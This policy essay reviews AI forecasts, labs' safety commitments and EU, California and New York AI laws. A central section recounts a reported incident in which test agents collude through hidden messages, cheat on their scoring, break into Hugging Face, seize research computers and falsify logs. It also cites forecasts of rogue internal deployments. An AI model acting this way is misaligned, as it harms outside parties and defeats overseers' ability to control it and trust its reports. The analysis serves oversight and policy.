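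The group had reasons each time. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75 percent. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. By April, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

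In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 percent.

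An outcome with a 4 percent chance could have happened by chance, but the group's range was more likely too narrow. The November forecast could be wrong in the other direction, because METR's estimate was the biggest reason for it. If the real acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the group will have to undo much of the revision.

Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

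AI researchers as a whole have given much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. For machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. The survey is now old, and its threshold is stricter than most definitions of AGI, but the gap is a good reason not to treat an average of expert opinions as a measurement.

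### Particular abilities

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. But average capability grew only a little faster than usual over those 14 months, with the best score on Epoch's index rising by about 21 points, compared with the 16 expected from the trend.

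Steady improvement can produce a jump like this. If a model's odds of solving a typical problem on a test grew by 60 percent a month, its score would rise from 5 percent to about 18 percent after three months, 59 percent after seven and 97 percent after 14. Predicting when the jump will come requires knowing how hard the problems are for AI, which is difficult to judge before models start solving them.

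The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was similarly surprised by models' hacking ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never got through the hardest one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models got through it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

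*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". The result was hard to predict from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, and GPT-6 Astra is only about 8 points ahead of that model on Epoch's index. However, the conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. The result is a poor guide to how often a real attack would succeed.

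On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made their discoveries separately and told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding the methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed and confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, The Record reported.

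Nobody outside a small circle can yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. But a defence was already available, because cryptographers had spent years preparing new standards in case the old ones were broken, though they expected quantum computers to be the cause. The two companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new standards, and both now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

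Models can also be less useful than their scores suggest. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone could have predicted those two models' scores exactly and still been wrong about how many jobs they would replace.

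### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The sandbox escape of July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI behaving in a way its developer didn't expect. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, to decide what safeguards they needed, and ran them with reduced safeguards for the test. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task with software tools, and meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to a research model that the company never intended to release.

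Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. Few agents gave up, and some found a way to leave messages where others could read them and began to cooperate on cheating.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

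Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the test's answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automatic scorer, which they expected to check how each agent had got its answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. An early report in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the attack's goal as stealing the test's solutions.

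| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI sees some of it |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service | OpenAI's security team repairs the service, without realising what the messages mean |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
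| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI system | The public, though not whose system it was |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | An OpenAI security alert |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack and announces it | Everyone |

OpenAI therefore did not learn what its models had done until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. *What happened*, a newsletter's account of the episode, confirms that the 16 July announcement blamed an AI system without identifying its owner.

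Most of the dates come from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, and that their review did not cover OpenAI's detection of the attack. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the investigators' report, though they say the report discloses every important removal. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Still, OpenAI's account is probably accurate on the main points, because it embarrasses the company.

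### How much of it people had foreseen

People had foreseen the kind of behaviour but not its scale. OpenAI says researchers have known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. METR had assessed the agents that four developers were using internally in February and March 2026. According to a summary in PulseAugur's *METR*, METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which copies run without the company's permission. METR thought such deployments couldn't yet withstand serious security measures.

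In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports having been wrong about five aspects of the incident: its scale, the amount of secret messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other, and their attempts to falsify records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records the investigators checked contained a falsified step, though only on a small scale.

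Earlier tests missed this partly because they used fewer agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a secret message board. A test with 100 agents would miss the problem 99 percent of the time, but a run of 30,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such agent. Others can then join in, even if they would never have started a board. Some of OpenAI's agents found the board, described the activity as unethical and left, so a model's average behaviour is a poor guide to what thousands of copies will do together.

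Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside the company that developed them. This personal forecast extrapolates from one alarming jump and could easily be off by a year. It may also be hard to check, because a successful hidden deployment would go undetected.

Part of the incident was predictable. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the people who dealt with the July outage didn't know what the messages meant. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious steps, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be too generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with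 the benefit of hindsight, but its teams could have communicated better without it.

Uncertainty about dates can also make little difference to policy. A government that needs three years to pass a law and bring it into force will be late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 or 2028, and would have no time to spare if one arrived at the end of 2029. The five months by which Fable 5.2 beat Epoch's trend would hardly affect its plans. But someone who believes the survey's date of 2047 has good reason to disagree with all of these forecasters about how urgent the law is.

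### Writing a rule for a surprise

Surprises of this kind strengthen the case for guardrails that work without a forecast, but they are also a reason to be less confident when proposing any particular rule. The formal argument from uncertainty establishes when waiting is worthwhile, but not what the law should require. One way to test a rule is to ask what it would have done in July 2026 if Congress had passed it in June.

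A law requiring tests before public release wouldn't have covered the model that led the attack. A law requiring developers to test in a secure sandbox would have applied, but OpenAI had already tested its sandbox and believed it was secure, so an inspector might well have approved the sandbox. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. A ban on messages between agents would have targeted the right behaviour, but few legislators would have thought of it, and OpenAI sells systems whose agents are supposed to communicate.

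Broader duties would have worked better. A law could have required OpenAI to monitor all internal use of its most capable models, or to tell an outside body about behaviour it couldn't explain. Either duty might have brought the events of late May to the attention of someone who understood them, without requiring lawmakers to predict what the next incident will look like. An embedded evaluator might have helped for the same reason.

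It is hard to decide when a broad duty to report applies. Tens of thousands of agents do many odd things in a week, and if a company reported all of them, the important one would be hard to find. If the law lets the company decide what counts as unexplained, it relies on the same judgement that failed in May. If the law lists the behaviours that count, it will probably leave out the next one. A sensible law would give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the tests finishing on time, but that person would still make mistakes.

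If-then rules have a related problem. A rule that imposed safeguards once a model broke into AISI's hardest network would have gone from irrelevant to urgent in a single generation of models, leaving no time to build them. Legislators could reduce the problem by using average capability, which is easier to predict, to decide when developers must prepare. For example, a law could require developers to have strong safeguards ready before any model reaches 180 on Epoch's index. On the September trend, a model would reach 180 around September 2027, and an error of 6 points would move that date by about five months. If progress has accelerated as much as METR's central estimate suggests, the date would come sooner. The law could then use tests of particular abilities to determine which safeguards developers must switch on.

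## How well developers have kept their commitments

Legislators would have less need to impose such duties if developers reliably kept their promises. Frontier developers have made public promises since 2023, so outsiders have had time to check some of them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House about testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies.

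Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13 percent. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Thomas would turn into a regulator, and each scored at least 60 percent.

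The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five must have averaged only about 54 percent. But companies have good reason to keep quiet about security, and some signatories train hardly any models, so they had few weights to protect.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A point doesn't prove much either, because the company may have done the same thing without the commitment. Some of the wording, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, also makes failure almost impossible to show. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what these companies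 had promised, but much weaker evidence about how much the companies did.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a better test because it originally included a promise to stop. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready.

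Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also urge the US government to regulate.

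| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets levels of danger with matching safeguards, and promises to pause if the safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed rules for testing; a broader exception |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
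| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No longer requires protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the current level |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
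| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; lets Anthropic show full risk reports to fewer staff |

Anthropic made two of its changes at awkward moments. In one, it stopped requiring its security standard to cover sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the same month it first had to meet that standard. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that criminals seeking help with a weapon are more likely to trick a model's filters than to recruit an employee to steal the model. But late changes like this make outsiders distrust promises that a company can edit.

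The other change concerned the threshold for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that on 10 February 2026 it decided Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks after the decision, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

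### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials would have been better evidence, but they took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

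Anthropic also blamed politics and technical limits. It had hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards were also more than any company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

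The main argument for withdrawing the promise was that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. But Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

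Williams and Freund also argue that, regardless of what rivals do, a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to admit that the model has crossed it. Without the automatic pause, the company can describe the danger more candidly.

### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes a promise to keep at least the safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic recommends the stronger measures, including security against most state hackers, to the industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

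Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not binding. The risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. Outsiders must review a report in some cases, such as when the models are extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version.

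Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match those rivals' precautions.

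Anthropic's promise to match rivals is much weaker than it sounds. A single secretive company could release Anthropic from it. Suppose Anthropic has four such rivals and each has a 90 percent chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is about 66 percent. If Anthropic could get strong evidence about each careful rival only half the time, the chance that it would have to act would fall to about 4 percent.

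Even the definition of automated research has been hard to settle, and Anthropic rewrote it in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4. One way to meet the current definition is for AI progress to run at about double its earlier rate, probably because AI is doing the research. In July the company decided that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That distinction could soon matter, because METR's central estimate in November put progress inside Anthropic at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

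### Whether it was a broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the change a breach of promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to pause, or who opposed a law because companies were already restraining themselves, would have reason to agree. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was and failed to correct people who believed it.

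Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see version 3.0 more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it thought would leave frontier development to less careful companies. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the extra danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

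This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty in February 2026, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to rely on such promises. If informed observers never expected the company to pause, the promise was worth much less between 2023 and 2026 than its wording suggested. Anthropic also gave up the pressure that came with a famous pledge. Releasing a model in breach of it would have caused a scandal and perhaps drawn in regulators, and Williams and Freund doubt that a risk report admitting an unacceptable danger would have the same effect.

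They also pointed out that if competition was the problem, Anthropic was obliged by its own logic to campaign harder for regulation. It has since done so through Amodei's proposals of June and November 2026.

### The Seoul commitments and the other developers

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. Even if all twelve had signed in Seoul, at least four signatories had no comparable framework a year after the deadline.

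The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic later dropped a similar promise from its own policy. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can honour the Seoul text by setting them very high or defining them loosely.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the broadest recent comparison. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. These are some of the results:

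| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. They called this "moving goalposts".

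Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives reasons to treat the grades with caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and several of the reviewers share its fears. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, objected that the method penalises companies whose customers add their own safety controls. The grades also reflect what the reviewers consider adequate, so a company could keep every promise and still fail. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

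OpenAI's framework now has an exception resembling the one in Anthropic's second version. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a clause allowing it to loosen its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, it said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly announce any change to its requirements.

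Such a clause is sensible for a single company, since a strict safeguard prevents less harm if criminals can use a competitor's model instead. But if several companies have one, a single release of a dangerous model without proper safeguards could lead them all to loosen theirs. If each of a company's four rivals has an independent 10 percent chance of making such a release, the chance that at least one does so is about 34 percent. Anthropic has a clause that works in the opposite direction. It will make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it doesn't promise to delay a model while it does so.

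### Promises and precautions that cost something

Developers have also kept promises when it was inconvenient. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out the danger they were meant to address. OpenAI slowed and restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra after rating its hacking ability "critical". Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the rating also led OpenAI to pause its largest reinforcement learning run in August, which cut off some business customers in the middle of tasks. If this account from a minor news site is right, it is the clearest case of a developer pausing training because of its own framework.

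Anthropic also kept its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, even after the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Voss reports that a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the label was unlawful. The record on military work in general is much less firm. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

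Anthropic acted quickly on its promise to admit outside evaluators. Amodei made the promise in September 2026, and by 15 October the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's first report from inside, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published three weeks later and shows both the value and the limits of that access. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and speeding up the race would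 work against the report's safety purpose. Even so, readers have to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning. This is still better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR is a more independent judge.

In November Amodei described several expensive delays at Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. He added that the six-week delay in training the next model could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

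Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. Rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price. Anthropic's staffing changes are a better sign of what it gave up. According to Nolan, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

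Most of these delays, though, did not fulfill a commitment, because version 3.4 left Anthropic free to go ahead. Its choice to wait is evidence against the suspicion that it dropped its pledge in order to stop being careful, but it could choose differently in the future.

### Kept, weakened or too vague to judge

| Commitment | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards if it can't rule out help with weapons | Applied them in May 2025 | Kept |
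| OpenAI: safeguards for "critical" hacking ability | Slowed Astra's release and restricted the model | Kept, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | METR had access within weeks, but Anthropic limited what it could publish | Kept |
| Seoul: publish a framework by February 2025 | At least four of sixteen signatories had none a year later | Kept by some, missed by others |
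| Anthropic: define tests for the next danger level in advance | Dropped in March 2025 | Weakened |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Dropped in February 2026, before any pause was due | Weakened |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause at certain dangers | Weakened or dropped, according to the Future of Life Institute | Weakened |
| White House: protect model weights | Eleven of sixteen signatories published no evidence | Too vague to judge |
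| White House: empower trust and safety teams | No agreed test of success | Too vague to judge |
| Seoul: stop if risks exceed the company's own thresholds | Companies choose and revise the thresholds | Too vague to judge |

Most of the promises companies kept required them to spend money or accept a few weeks' delay. The promises they weakened included those that could have forced them to stop indefinitely while rivals continued. This gives some reason to expect a developer to honour a promise to run a test, add a filter or give an evaluator access, but very little reason to expect it to honour one that would make it lose its place at the frontier, which is the kind that matters most if AGI turns out to be dangerous.

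There is also a bias in the other direction. The companies with the most visible failures are often those that promised the most, since a company that never made a pause pledge can't be accused of dropping one.

### Bad faith, competition or poor drafting

If companies break commitments they never meant to keep, the remedy is to catch and punish them. If competition leads them to break their commitments, their rivals need to be bound by the same ones. Commitments too vague for anyone to tell what was promised need to be written more clearly.

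A company acts in bad faith if it claims to follow a rule while breaking it. There is some evidence of this. Murati testified that Altman had misled her about whether a new model could skip an internal safety board. The Future of Life Institute also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring in public than their companies' conduct justified. However, when companies weakened their commitments, they mostly published the changes and gave reasons. Hidden breaches are still possible, because companies write most of the documents that outsiders use to judge them. Embedded evaluators, whistleblower protection and penalties for false statements would help to uncover any such breaches.

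Competition best explains the loss of the pause pledges. Anthropic gave it as the main reason, OpenAI's exception refers to it directly, and in the race model even developers who dread a disaster cut precautions. It is also the most flattering explanation for a company to give, because it blames someone else. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead will be a useful test of this explanation. If Anthropic gained a clear lead with a model that could automate research and didn't delay until it could make a strong case for safety, it could no longer blame its rivals.

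The main problem with the White House commitments is poor drafting, which also affects the thresholds in safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as success, apply only to companies they suit, and require evidence that outsiders can verify, such as a public report after six months. The first deadlines in the 2026 White House accord fall on 31 December, and the companies that signed it could still publish such a report.

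More precise commitments could also lead companies to promise less. In a 2024 review of its own conduct, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. This was a breach only because Anthropic had promised to test every three months rather than "regularly." Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policy more flexible, and it extended the interval to six months.

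One remedy therefore can't replace another. An honest auditor who examined Anthropic the day after it adopted version 3.0 would have found no breach of the promise to pause, because Anthropic had already deleted the promise. To prevent the deletion, someone outside the company would need the power to refuse it, and would have to hold Anthropic's competitors to the same rule.

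## How well governments have written and enforced AI rules

A government can stop a company from dropping a promise and hold its rivals to the same rule, but only if officials write the rule well and enforce it. Governments have had less time than developers to build a record. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and so has Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The earliest duties under these laws took effect only in August 2025.

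### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10²³ training operations as a guide to which models count, if they can generate language, images or video. Developers of all these models have documentation and copyright duties. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can add others, according to guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025).

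California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical. Both legally require safety frameworks, which companies had invented for themselves.

| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; send the state quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use | The same, plus registration with the state |
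| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

The maximum European fine for a company with $30 billion in annual sales is $900 million. The same company would owe that much under SB 53 only after 900 violations. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply with the European rules, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

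None of these laws states how safe a model has to be. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticizes the AI Act for telling companies to reduce risks without specifying by how much or how to measure the reduction. SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi (2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while government bodies check their claims. So far California relies more on trust than on verification, since it receives summaries and not the test results behind them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, found no independent way in either state's law to verify those summaries.

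### Europe's first enforcement

In August 2026, within four weeks of getting new powers, the European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and then risks a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or order a company to take specific measures.

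OpenAI had already notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, as the Act requires, Euractiv reported. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

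By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The investigations may fail because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant its agents to leave the laboratory. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but some lawyers disagree because of the exclusion.

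Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Kwon and Casper also argue that using AI to speed up commercial development isn't "scientific research" in the Act's sense. On that reading, the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment, the theory Bloomberg's sources described. The Commission would probably have a better case over models OpenAI was preparing to sell than over the research model that caused most of the damage.

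If a formal case opens in December, it will come five months after the attack. That is quick for a competition or privacy regulator, but slow compared with the technology. OpenAI released two stronger models in that time. The Commission also depends heavily on what the companies tell it. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

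### California's law and the Hugging Face attack

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, without following its own safety commitments, Fortune reported. Breaking such commitments became illegal in January, when SB 53 took effect. The allegation came from a campaign group and is not a legal finding.

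The law did worse in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model's deception of its developer, on the same conditions as in the FRONTIER Act. A break-in that injured nobody could therefore be exempt from reporting, however alarming it was. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement.

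State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down, and let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the protection. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who repairs an overloaded server and finds AI agents passing each other messages might not qualify.

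In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older law. The suit accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

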